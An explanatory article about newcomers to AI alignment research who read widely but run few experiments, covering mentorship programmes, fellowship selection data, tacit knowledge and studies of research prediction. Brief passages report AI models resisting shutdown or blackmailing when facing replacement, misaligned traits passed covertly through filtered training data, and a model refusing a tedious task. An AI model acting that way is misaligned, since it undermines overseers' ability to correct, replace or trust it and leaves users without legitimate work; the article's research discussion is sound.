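# Newcomers to AI alignment who read widely but rarely run experiments

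## Alignment research and how people enter it

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, especially as the systems grow more capable. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers misuse, computer security and government policy. Most programmes that train alignment researchers serve the wider field too. Few universities offer a degree in alignment, so most newcomers begin by reading about it, alone or in a discussion group, and later apply to work under an experienced researcher. Experienced researchers often complain that many newcomers have read widely but run almost no experiments.

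### Conceptual and empirical research

Conceptual research proceeds by argument, definition, thought experiment or mathematics, without experiments on models. A standard example is instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A capable system whose goal is to prove theorems can't prove any more if its operators switch it off, so if it plans ahead, it has a reason to prevent that. The same applies to a system whose goal is to run a factory. Nobody has to build in a wish to go on existing, because having a goal and being able to plan for it are enough to produce one. A critic can answer that the argument only covers systems with long-range goals, or that designers might make a system indifferent to shutdown. A defender can then offer a more precise definition of "goal", and the debate can continue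 for years without anyone running an experiment.

Empirical research tests claims by running experiments on models. For example, fellows in a programme run by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, studied an effect they named subliminal learning. They used a "teacher" model that preferred owls to generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those sequences. The student also came to prefer owls, though the numbers had no evident connection with birds. The effect persisted when the fellows filtered the data rigorously, and it transmitted misaligned behaviour as well as harmless preferences. It occurred only when teacher and student shared the same base model, meaning the same underlying network before any special training. Developers often train one model on another's output, and checking that output for bad content would not catch traits passed on this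 way.

Theoretical and empirical alignment research call for somewhat different people. The 2022 guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* describes theoretical projects as those a researcher can mostly settle by thinking and writing, perhaps with a little programming, and empirical projects as those that try to achieve or understand something new with current machine learning systems. It divides theoretical work into mathematics, which tends to end in a proof or a new formal framework, and a more philosophical kind. Both count as conceptual research, since neither depends on experimental results. The guide says theorists need extremely strong judgement about what to believe because they get so little correction from reality.

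### Why the early field was mostly reading matter

For most of its history, the field offered little besides conceptual research, in the form of essays and mathematics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California dates from 2000 and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005, and for years afterwards there were few other organizations like them. The systems that worried their researchers did not exist. Software of the early 2010s could label photographs or play simple video games, but no one could test whether it would deceive its operators when it stood to gain by doing so.

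Much of this writing appeared on forums. LessWrong, which opened in 2009, is the main discussion site of the rationalist community, a loose group of people interested in reasoning more accurately. The Alignment Forum, a companion site for more technical posts, followed in 2018. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, took up the risk from advanced AI as one of their main causes and discussed it on a forum of their own. Posts on these sites carried arguments, objections and replies that no textbook had collected, so that knowing the field largely meant having read them. The 2022 career guide assumed that its readers already knew the case for alignment work, and for anyone who did not, it listed several long essays to read first. (It also told them to learn deep learning and to replicate published papers, so the advice to get one's hands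 dirty is not new.)

Capable language models let newcomers test many old questions by experiment. From 2020 onwards, outsiders could send text to such a model over the internet and study the reply, and developers soon released others that anyone with suitable hardware could download, retrain and inspect the internals of. To study whether a model would resist shutdown, for example, an experimenter can now write a scenario in which a model working as an office assistant discovers a plan to replace it, and then see what it does. Anthropic reports that models from several laboratories resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict over goals.

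A result like that is relevant to instrumental convergence but doesn't settle the question. A model trained on many thrillers might produce a blackmail threat by imitating them, without any plan to survive. But the two explanations predict different behavior, so one can test them by varying the scenario.

In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an early 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, host Nathan Labenz interviewed Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the MATS fellowship. Labenz found it amazing that safety theorists had anticipated deceptive behaviour so well "in the absence of any actual systems to work with". Kidd partly disagreed. He said language models understood human values better than many in the field had expected, and although experimenters could set up situations in which a model deceived its users, they had usually given the model the objective it was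 serving. He knew of few cases, if any, in which sustained and coherent deception had arisen spontaneously from training. The early texts were therefore only partly right, and researchers needed experiments to find out which parts had held up.

The field is small but has grown quickly. Organisations devoted to AI safety employed roughly 300 people on technical research in 2022 and 600 in 2025, with another 500 or so in governance and other non-technical work. These counts leave out many academics who work on the same problems under other names. BlueDot Impact, which runs the best-known introductory courses, speaks of "a few thousand people" working to make AI go well.

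### From the forums to a fellowship

The most common first steps are modest. ML4Good (2026), which runs nine-day training camps for about 20 people, looks for applicants with experience such as completing a BlueDot or university course or attending a local student group's events. Many people come through the forums. Labenz's understanding is that many MATS participants over the years came from the discussion around Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, and brought its assumptions with them, including that nobody would manage to teach an AI system human values.

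A reading course gives this private study some structure. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is free and online and takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants read and write for two or three hours, then join about eight others for a two-hour discussion led by an AI safety expert. Hands-on work comes afterwards, in a separate Project Sprint that graduates can apply for. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people across all its courses since 2022. It reports that 25% land "impactful roles" within six months, though it decides which roles count.

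After such a course, people mostly want a position. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* includes an older survey of 61 people about AGI Safety Fundamentals, an earlier reading course. The vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next, and many also planned to read more.

Fellowships pay newcomers to do research for a few months under a mentor. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. That is about twice the number of staff at AI safety organisations in 2025, which suggests that fellows will face strong competition for jobs afterwards.

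MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, is among the largest programmes. Its coming winter programme runs full time for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. Fellows receive a $19,200 stipend, housing and weekday meals, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Those with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can stay for another six or twelve months, and about 80% of those who apply for an extension get one. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues recorded 63 scholars and 20 mentors in the winter 2023–24 programme. By summer 2026 a cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and that year MATS moved to three cohorts annually (MATS, 2026).

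Getting in is hard. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Applicants could choose several tracks. The empirical track drew 1,683 applicants and the theory track 687, and similar shares received offers (6.4% and 5.2%). Other fellowships commonly accept 1% to 5% of applicants. *Should I apply to a 3-5% acceptance rate fellowship?* offers a rough guess that these rates have held steady for about two years because the programmes have added places as fast as interest has grown.

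Applicants who have already done some research have an advantage in selection. For the empirical track in summer 2026, MATS based 50% of an applicant's score on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. For the following winter's cohort, it gave empirical applicants one or two standard assessments of technical implementation and of research taste, the judgement used in open-ended research decisions such as which problem to pick. The coding assessment alone takes three to five hours. Labenz, summing up the interview with Kidd, called some tangible research output a requirement "for practical purposes". A newcomer who has prepared only by reading is therefore likely to struggle at the application stage.

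MATS counted 631 alumni in August 2026 and reported that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. MATS rejects about 94% of its applicants, and many of the people it picks might have found such work anyway, so the gap between this figure and BlueDot's 25% doesn't show that fellowships work three times as well as courses. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* makes the broader point that a placement rate cannot separate people a programme brought into the field from those it only helped enter sooner.

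### What mentors do, and two kinds of researcher

A mentor at MATS meets each fellow for at least an hour a week and answers questions on Slack in between. According to *Applying to MATS*, they usually scope an independent project together in the early weeks. Some mentors in MATS's *Summer 2026* listing propose several projects for the fellow to choose from and use the weekly hour to go through the fellow's research log. Others assign the direction and let the fellow choose the tactics. MATS (2025) warned applicants that mentors also differ in whether they focus on low-level details or strategy, and whether they care more about the output or the process. Research managers on the MATS staff hold separate weekly meetings to help fellows who are stuck.

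MATS also has names for the kinds of researcher it sees. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024) introduced them, drawing on 31 interviews with senior people in the field. An Iterator is a strong empiricist who runs many experiments within an existing research agenda. A Connector is a strong conceptual thinker who links theory to experiments and starts new agendas. MATS kept both terms when it interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025.

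According to yams and colleagues, most Connectors know enough to design and run experiments, and they use their theories to decide which ones are worth running. This distinguishes them from the well-read newcomers mentors complain about.

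## The pattern of much reading and few experiments

The newcomers whom mentors complain about have read extensively about alignment, want to do research on it, have gone months without testing any of their own beliefs about it, and have not decided when to stop preparing. Extensive reading alone doesn't distinguish them, because good researchers usually read a great deal too. If any one of the four conditions is missing, most of the trouble disappears. For example, someone who reads for two months and then starts an experiment on a date they chose beforehand is just studying.

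### What counts as a test

The condition about testing is the hardest to apply because people disagree about what counts as a test. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who advises junior colleagues, gives a workable definition in *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* (2023). Chan defines touching reality as getting concrete feedback on whether an idea is right. This usually means writing code and running an experiment on a model, and less often means stating the idea precisely enough to prove new, non-trivial theorems about it. Michael Dennis, whom Chan quotes, thinks a theory reaches the threshold when its creator can use it to discover their own mistakes.

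By this standard, a mathematician who proves theorems about rational agents and has never trained a model falls outside the pattern, as long as the theorems claim something. In *My most common advice for junior researchers* (2026), Chan recommends checking whether a theorem is vacuous and trying theoretical claims on small concrete cases. Suppose a theorist proposes a measure of how different two models are and calls it a distance. The distance from A to B must then equal the distance from B to A, and going through C can't be shorter than going directly. The theorist can start looking for a failure with just three points. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, fails the first requirement because swapping the two distributions generally changes the result.

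Chan's other example concerns the idea that neural networks generalise better when training leaves them in a broad valley of the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. A standard measure of breadth uses the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. This works for a valley shaped like x² + y². For x⁴ + y⁴, every second derivative at the bottom is zero, so the Hessian can't describe the valley's breadth. Someone could read about broad valleys for half a year without learning this, though working it out by hand takes five minutes.

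A researcher who reads forty papers before starting a project also doesn't fit the pattern, as long as the project determines which papers matter and when to stop reading. If the reading list is still growing after six months and the research question has changed four times, the review has become open-ended.

People who are still choosing a career are harder to classify. A data scientist who reads three books and takes a course to decide whether she believes advanced AI is dangerous isn't failing at research, because she hasn't yet decided to do any. But the choice can go on indefinitely. Neel Nanda, who supervises MATS fellows in interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), told newcomers in 2025 that people trying to enter the field commonly obsess over finding the optimal thing to do and forget that they have to do something. One newcomer who recognised the habit would follow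 links until an article recommended a different plan, half adopt it, and keep reading until the next article recommended another. Someone at that stage does want to do research, and all four conditions can hold.

Newcomers who write code can also fall into this pattern. They can spend two months tidying the software for a training run without ever using it to investigate a question. Chan says explicitly that writing code or inventing a formalism doesn't count until the newcomer gets some feedback on the idea.

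### Chan's explanation

Chan wrote his post in about three hours at the end of 2022. He had noticed that new machine learning researchers tended to fail in one of two ways. Some make too little contact with reality. They read a few papers that their friends are excited about, form an ambitious hypothesis about a big problem and spend months drafting a detailed plan, then discover that the components work much less well than they expected. Others refuse to form what Chan calls gears-level models, meaning detailed accounts of why something works. They believe experimental results even when these make no sense, so they search more or less blindly, make small improvements and follow whatever is popular. Chan associates the first failure with readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and the second with academic and industry researchers. He presents this as a stereotype and says he has failed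 in both ways himself.

Chan's case for testing early begins with the newcomer's own ideas, many of which will be bad because the newcomer doesn't yet know the field's main results. Published ideas can be bad too. Abstracts often claim more than the results support, sometimes through white lies but more often because a result depends on quirks of the original experimental setup. Even a sound algorithm may fail in someone else's hands, since papers leave out assumptions and coding details, and the errors accumulate when a project combines several unfamiliar methods. If a plan relies on five published techniques, each with an independent 80% chance of working as described, all five will work only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A planner who has read five persuasive papers may overlook this. Chan adds that a concrete example helps other people give useful advice. Without one, the newcomer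 and adviser may wrongly believe they understood each other.

None of this was new, as Chan says. He suggests three reasons people don't act on it and illustrates each from his own career.

One is a feeling that ideas are scarce, a concept he takes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. People who expect never to have another idea keep polishing the one they have. In late 2016 and early 2017, Chan spent a month on neural networks that would process a sentence by following its grammatical tree, because it seemed obvious to him that language was tree-shaped. An early version of the software library TensorFlow gave him so much trouble that he mostly fixed implementation details and ran few new experiments. The idea was wrong, and he thinks he would have noticed much sooner if he had made up small tasks on which tree-shaped networks ought to win and trained small models on them. He would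 also have taken the implementation trouble as evidence against the idea if he had felt free to drop it.

Newcomers also run few experiments because they defer to published papers. At the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, Chan joined a project on Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to estimate how uncertain their predictions are. The team planned to use these estimates to choose which questions to ask when learning what a person values. Impressive papers had appeared between 2015 and 2017, and many people at the centre were enthusiastic, but several months of work produced nothing. A few months later, an engineer there found that many such algorithms, including the one Chan's project used, often failed to approximate toy distributions in only four dimensions. The finding seems never to have been published. Chan wants newcomers to quickly check the parts of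 conventional wisdom they intend to build on, not to throw it all out.

He thinks the biggest cause is aversion to tedious work. Discussing ideas with friends is more fun than cleaning data. On a different project, about learning values, he put off the experiments for a month and a half. Another time, a conference rejected a paper explicitly because it lacked a study with human participants. Running one would have been simple, but he didn't want to, so he dropped the project. He notes that this was during the pandemic and that he was already feeling gloomy. He now thinks newcomers overestimate how unpleasant such work is and don't realise that it gets less tedious with practice.

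Nanda replied under the post that the strongest reason in his case was procrastination. Even when he knows which experiment to run, he rarely has a reason to run it today. For days or weeks he had put off experiments that then took one to three hours and gave very useful results. Chan answered that procrastination explains why people don't do anything, but doesn't obviously explain why they put off testing their ideas more than, say, writing them up in a document.

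Chan seems right about this. If procrastination were the only cause, newcomers would put off their reading too, and they evidently don't. But the two explanations are compatible. Newcomers put off experiments because the work is tedious, and since nobody is waiting for the results, nothing prompts them to return to it.

Chan's stories match the four conditions only loosely. He was already working on research projects in all of them, and he was writing code during the month he spent on tree-shaped networks. A series of academic papers, not forum posts, misled him about Bayesian networks. The stories are good evidence of how a capable person avoids a decisive test, but weaker evidence about people who read forums and do little else.

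### What Chan thought two years later

In December 2024 Chan reviewed the post and described the people who had prompted it. In the second half of 2022 he had talked with fellows at MATS, participants in an interpretability programme called REMIX, and various bright young people coming to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on AI safety. He called them "kiddos". The typical one had read a small number of machine learning papers and a medium amount of forum writing, and was trying to combine several recently learned ideas into an ambitious project. Some were working on projects their mentors had assigned.

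This picture is milder than the usual complaint. These people had done a medium amount of forum reading and read a few papers, which doesn't make them widely read, and they had at least picked something to do. But they had no sense of how unreliable the ideas they were combining were. Chan wrote that in modern machine learning, one can't take several published ideas and expect them to work together out of the box.

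He still agreed with the advice, and would have added that small concrete results keep most researchers motivated. But he no longer actively recommended the post, because he thought the field had moved substantially towards experiments, especially during 2024. When he wrote it, ChatGPT was a month old and GPT-4 had not come out. People expected advanced AI later and thought about safety in more conceptual terms. By late 2024, researchers could run experiments on many questions that had been conceptual in 2022. Testing models for dangerous capabilities had become a major line of work, and a first experiment there can be as simple as pasting a prompt into a chatbot. Anthropic had become the central employer, and was known to hire junior researchers largely for their ability to get machine learning results quickly. Several other researchers, including Nanda, had also published similar advice.

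In his introduction to *(Lawrence's) Reflections on Research*, a collection that includes the post, Chan says that he aimed much of it at his past self. He adds that the "law of equal and opposite advice" applies, meaning that some readers would do better to follow the reverse of his advice.

### Newcomers' own accounts

Some of the best evidence comes from people describing themselves. Olli Järviniemi wrote *Part 2* (2024), which he subtitled a rant about LessWrong culture, shortly after joining an alignment research programme. He had absorbed several ideas from the forum, including Yudkowsky's remark that he had worked out the difficulties of alignment "using the null string as input", meaning from nothing. Another was the complaint that most safety researchers avoid the hard problems and do easy work that is sure to yield a paper. A third was that alignment differs from ordinary science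 because trial and error won't be enough.

Järviniemi took all this to mean that he should sit down and think out how to align a superintelligence. He couldn't, so he did nothing, or something only loosely connected with the problem. He says each idea steered him away from a normal part of research. There seemed little point in studying earlier work if the great insights come from nowhere, and suspicion of publishable papers extended to any project small enough to finish. Distrust of trial and error made experiments seem irrelevant, and the instruction to tackle the hard part first ruled out practising on easier versions of the problem. He says repeatedly that these were his interpretations and may not be what anyone intended.

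He changed his mind after watching researchers at work. They relied heavily on earlier results, ran experiments and made small improvements. He heard someone say that alignment had turned out to be less about clever ideas than about "doing a bunch of kinda annoying things", and he remembered the comment. He now thought that ideas were plentiful. Coming up with one might take ten seconds or an hour, while carrying it out properly might take ten hours or a year of full-time work.

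This is close to Chan's diagnosis, including the mistaken belief that ideas are scarce and the annoying work. But Järviniemi's remedy starts with reading. He advises his earlier self to pick one researcher with good judgement, print out a dozen or more of their posts and go through them line by line, marking every new consideration. He spent much of his first week in the programme doing this with the posts of Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, and says he learned a lot. So he had been reading poorly as well as doing too little.

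A software developer who tried to move into alignment in 2022, and later wrote about the experience for other effective altruists, fits the pattern more closely. The developer allowed six months for the switch and spent too much of that year working through a reading curriculum and taking notes, despite being clearly better suited to engineering. The developer later advised splitting time 60/40 between theory and practice rather than 90/10. The developer's next mistake was different, spending 453 hours over most of a year on a single risky project that, in hindsight, should have stopped months earlier.

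Richard Möhn regretted something like the opposite of the pattern. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes four years of trying to become an independent researcher from Kagoshima in southern Japan. Möhn experimented with interrupting learning agents, began implementing a planning algorithm in the hope that one organisation would hire him, improved a program belonging to another, and later drew up 23 possible research projects and ran experiments for one of them. He had nine months of funding from Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, and then failed to get more. Two weeks after publishing the essay he added that his biggest strategic mistake had probably been to chase results and jobs from the beginning. Had he spent 2016 to 2018 studying the basics of machine learning, he thought, he would have produced results much faster in 2019. (He was by then learning those basics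 for the third time.)

That December he softened his verdict. Perhaps the projects had been fine, but he should have kept them in one area so that each built on the last. He also lived far from other researchers and knew few of them, so we can't attribute his failure to a lack of study alone. Still, Möhn ran experiments and didn't get far, so a newcomer who follows the usual advice can also fail.

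*AI safety technical pipeline does not teach how to start having novel thoughts*, an undated page on Issa Rice's wiki, blames the way people enter the field. Newcomers get books, posts and discussions, in the hope that they will learn to think well "by osmosis". On this view, they need more support, such as a list of easy open problems like the ones a supervisor gives a first-year doctoral student. If that is right, many newcomers read for so long because nobody has offered them anything else to do.

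### Whether the pattern persists, and how common it is

In 2026, BlueDot Impact still describes the audience for its introductory course, *AGI Strategy*, as people who have read some essays and watched the talks. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) BlueDot invites those who have "been reading and thinking" and are ready to act, and says that its recent participants shared "a bias toward action", but it doesn't ask applicants to have run an experiment. The course follows the same format of reading, writing and discussion as BlueDot's technical course, so a keen reader can finish it without having tested anything. That format is reasonable for a course that also serves future policy staff. BlueDot's description is recruitment copy and shows only that it considers such readers worth addressing.

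Research fellowships require much more. *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* required applicants for a place under Nanda's supervision in 2025 to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and to send him a write-up, which nobody could do by reading alone. About 32 of them would go on to a five-week trial, and about 8 of those to the full programme. For its empirical track in summer 2026, MATS also penalised applicants whose experience was distant from the work they had applied for. According to its *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, selectors multiplied these applicants' research scores by 0.60. Since research skills made up half of the total, this could lower an otherwise perfect applicant's score by a fifth.

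Chan's advice has changed too. By April 2026, he most often told junior collaborators to run quick sanity checks on their data. His examples come from people who already run experiments. One is a study that accidentally ran the model with reasoning turned off. Another is a model that scores zero on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 1,023 moves with ten discs, because it refuses the task as too tedious, not because it lacks the method. In *Common advice #3* (2026), he urges researchers to ask "why" one more time, which helps people who have results but no explanation, a weakness he once associated with academia and industry.

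All this agrees with his claim that the field has turned towards experiments. But he now advises people who are already research collaborators, while in 2022 he was talking to new arrivals. If fellowships turn away applicants who have tested nothing, mentors will see fewer such people even if just as many exist. The pattern clearly hasn't vanished, since Nanda was still warning newcomers about it in 2025 and at least one of them agreed.

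Claims about how common this pattern is rest on impressions. Chan thought that too little contact with reality was "far more common in our community" than the opposite mistake, but neither he nor Nanda gave a count. MATS's finding that the field has too many inexperienced Connectors suggests the pattern is common but doesn't measure it. The AGI Safety Fundamentals survey doesn't measure it either, since someone who plans to read more may also be running experiments every week. MATS's application scores don't show how long a weak applicant has been reading, and they leave out everybody who never applied.

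The link with effective altruism and rationalism rests on even thinner evidence. Establishing it would require comparing newcomers from those communities with equally inexperienced people from elsewhere, such as physics graduates who had never heard of LessWrong. Chan drew his impression from MATS, REMIX and the Bay Area, where he probably met relatively few such outsiders. Järviniemi traces his own paralysis to things he read on LessWrong and describes convincingly how that happened, but he is one person. Nanda calls it a common mistake among "academic types" to spend months reading as many papers as they can find before writing any code. The forums may add some reasons for putting off experiments, such as a low opinion of ordinary research, but academics also put them off without LessWrong's influence.

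## Empirical instincts and whether reading can supply them

Mentors who tell newcomers to run experiments usually assume that experiments teach empirical instincts that reading can't. These instincts are a feel for how models behave and which results to trust. If the mentors are right, someone who has read for a year still has most of the learning ahead of them. But if reading can teach some of these instincts, newcomers who change how they read might learn part of what experiments teach with less time and effort.

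### What the instincts are

Someone with good empirical instincts can predict roughly how an experiment will turn out, notice when a result looks wrong, judge how hard a piece of work will be, and choose an informative next test. Experienced researchers often use all four abilities within a few minutes, so they look like a single talent.

Suppose a newcomer wants to know whether a language model represents internally that a statement is false. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. The newcomer writes 1,000 true statements and 1,000 false ones, trains the probe and gets 99.5% accuracy. Someone who has only read about probes would see this as a success. An experienced researcher would have expected a lower score and would suspect the data. Perhaps the newcomer made the false statements by adding "not" to true ones, so the probe just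 detects the word "not". Testing this on true statements that contain "not", such as "Whales are not fish", takes ten minutes. The experienced researcher would also know that training the probe is easier than writing false statements with no such giveaway, which could take weeks.

The abilities depend on each other. A result is surprising only to someone who expected something else, so a person who predicts badly will also miss suspect results. Misjudging difficulty wastes time too, as when Chan lost a month to his tree-shaped networks.

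Research taste is broader, since it affects every research decision without an obvious right answer. By Nanda's definition, that includes deciding which oddities in the data deserve a closer look and which experiment would separate two explanations, so it overlaps heavily with empirical instincts. It also includes choosing the problem and working out what the findings mean. Someone could predict experimental results very well and still spend three years on a question that doesn't matter.

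Nanda doesn't think taste is a single thing either. Part of it is gut feeling, which develops slowly through repeated exposure and feedback. Another part is a conceptual framework, which in interpretability means knowing how the models are built, what the main results are and what each technique can reveal. Then there is a picture of which problems matter, and enough conviction to keep going when experiments fail. He thinks people can learn the framework and the wider picture much more easily from papers and from talking to experts. So even a mentor who warns newcomers against months of reading accepts that it supplies part of taste, and the dispute is mainly about the gut feeling. (Conviction tends to arrive too early. Nanda often mentors people who are far too attached to flawed ideas, and says that watching a few of them fail helps a lot.)

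### The laser that nobody could build from the articles

The case against reading rests largely on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people can't fully put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins gives school algebra as an example. A teacher can state the rule for moving a term across the equals sign, but pupils must also know that x means the same in chalk as in ink, and that it may stand for a different number in the next exercise. Nobody taught them this as a list of rules, and such a list would be endless.

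*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examines how such knowledge travels between laboratories. In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new carbon dioxide laser that worked at ordinary air pressure, where an electrical discharge usually collapses into an arc. The laser avoided this by sending very short pulses across the tube instead of along it. Physicists called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days.

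In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later visited the five North American laboratories that had passed on the technique. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Twice, Collins heard of people who had failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

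Collins's examples show what the articles left out. One design needed electrodes of a special curved shape. The source laboratory supplied the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which one laboratory found impossibly difficult. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. In another case, success depended on the inductance of a transformer, which people then thought insignificant. The experts couldn't have written all this down because they didn't know it themselves. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the device worked.

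Not all of the missing knowledge was tacit, because some physicists deliberately held things back. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article contained "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins also concedes that his case was probably unusually favourable to his argument, since the field was new and the work experimental. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers. A team trying to follow it started by telephoning its authors, and Collins didn't yet know whether the team would succeed. Reading did help in one respect, since most of the British physicists learned from a short note in *New Scientist* that the laser worked at all.

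Machine learning is easier to pass on than laser building because researchers can publish their code. A newcomer who downloads it gets the equivalent of the laser's right transformer without having to know that the transformer matters. But the code doesn't show which of its settings matter. A setting the newcomer changes may be like the laser's electrodes, which could be very rough, or like its transformer, which had to be right. Chan's complaint that published algorithms fail in other people's hands is about the same missing knowledge.

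Collins's physicists got their lasers working mainly through contact with people who already had a working one, followed by more failures and more telephone calls. So his study supports finding a good mentor at least as strongly as it supports experimenting alone. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he later compared science to "learning a language or culture", which people seldom manage from a grammar book or by themselves.

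### Instinct as evidence already absorbed

L Rudolf L, who interviewed Nanda and other researchers about research skill and later took part in MATS, has a less mysterious explanation. Researchers can never test every possible explanation or run every possible experiment, so those with good taste start with the likely ones. Rudolf thinks experienced researchers do this better because they have seen more evidence and absorbed it, partly as explicit beliefs and partly as hunches.

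Small differences in judgement compound over a project, just as small risks do in a plan that combines several published methods. In Rudolf's example of a four-step proof, someone who picks the right move at each step 80% of the time succeeds in 41% of attempts, while someone who picks it 60% of the time succeeds in 13%.

Rudolf also measures the gap between two researchers in bits. One bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely explanations. A researcher who needs 10 more bits to identify the answer has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 explanations left. A colleague with five bits less evidence has 2¹⁵ = 32,768, which is 32 times as many.

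How much this matters depends on how the colleague searches. An ideal experiment with a yes-or-no answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, so the better-informed researcher needs 10 such experiments and the colleague needs 15, or 50% more. But if they check candidates one at a time, the colleague should expect 32 times as much work. Newcomers are more likely to check one at a time, because knowing how to design an experiment that splits the possibilities evenly is one of the instincts they lack. So they start with less evidence and also learn less from each experiment.

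If Rudolf is right, reading should help, because a published result is evidence too. He lists reading as one of three ways to acquire taste, along with running experiments and asking a more experienced person to rate one's ideas. Asking a mentor is by far the fastest. A large experiment might take a month, or roughly 720 hours, while a mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour, which Rudolf reckons is about 7,000 times as fast. This compares only the amount of feedback, and Rudolf accepts that a mentor's opinion is worth less than an actual result.

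He sees two problems with papers. First, journals and conferences mostly publish ideas that worked. If researchers try a certain kind of idea 100 times, it works 10 times, and they publish nine of the successes and two of the failures, a diligent reader will see it work 82% of the time. The true rate is 10%, and reading more papers of the same kind won't correct the mistake. Second, a passive reader easily believes they would have guessed the result. Someone who reads that a student model picked up its teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers may feel that this was always likely, and so never find out how bad their prediction would have been.

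### How well experienced researchers predict

If experience supplies these instincts, experienced researchers should be able to judge from a description whether an idea will work. Several groups have tested this, and the researchers did surprisingly badly.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could tell which of two competing ideas from conference papers had done better on a set of benchmarks, without seeing the results. A pair might be two methods of jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its safety training). The researchers also recruited 25 human experts for comparison. On ideas from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random.

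Another group had researchers carry out the ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, started with ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some by human experts and some by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers had already rated these on paper. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each on implementing them and wrote short papers on the results. A panel of 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 10:

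| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| 19 human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| 24 AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| 24 AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

The reviewers had been much too optimistic about the AI ideas. They had also failed to pick out the best human ideas, although the average scores for those ideas' novelty, excitement and effectiveness hardly changed. The correlation between an idea's effectiveness score before and after was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The AI ideas that had looked most exciting tended to end up less exciting than the other AI ideas (a correlation of −0.32).

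These correlations are imprecise. With only 19 human ideas, the true correlation for effectiveness could be nearly 0.5. Different reviewers did the rating before and after, and ordinary disagreement between them also pulls a correlation towards zero. Even so, this is little evidence that experts can tell from a proposal which prompting method will work.

The reviewers' comments help to explain why. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the experiments would succeed, and one admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished papers complained of missing comparisons with older methods, high computing costs and results that might not generalise, almost none of which the proposal reviewers had raised. The researchers who ran the experiments also found that one AI idea called for a dataset that didn't exist. Six ideas called for studies with human raters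 that were too slow or expensive, so the researchers used automatic scoring instead, though leaving those six out didn't change the main result. Much of what the proposal reviewers missed concerned difficulty and experimental design, which are easy to overlook before anyone tries to run the experiment.

Safety researchers don't seem to agree much about proposals either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) recruited ten of them from MATS and Constellation, a research centre, with between six months and four years of experience in the field. These researchers rated 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each set of three alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within the pair and revised their scores. The study checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences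 of the researchers in the other pair, whom they hadn't talked to.

Before the discussions, the preferences matched 53% of the time, which is about chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and afterwards they matched 49% of the time. Agreement reached 68% only among researchers who had discussed the proposals and reported strong confidence, who supplied 65 of the 353 comparisons. When those researchers also scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale, agreement rose to 83%, though on fewer than 20 comparisons. So safety researchers share some judgement about proposals, mostly in clear cases, and they have some idea which cases are clear.

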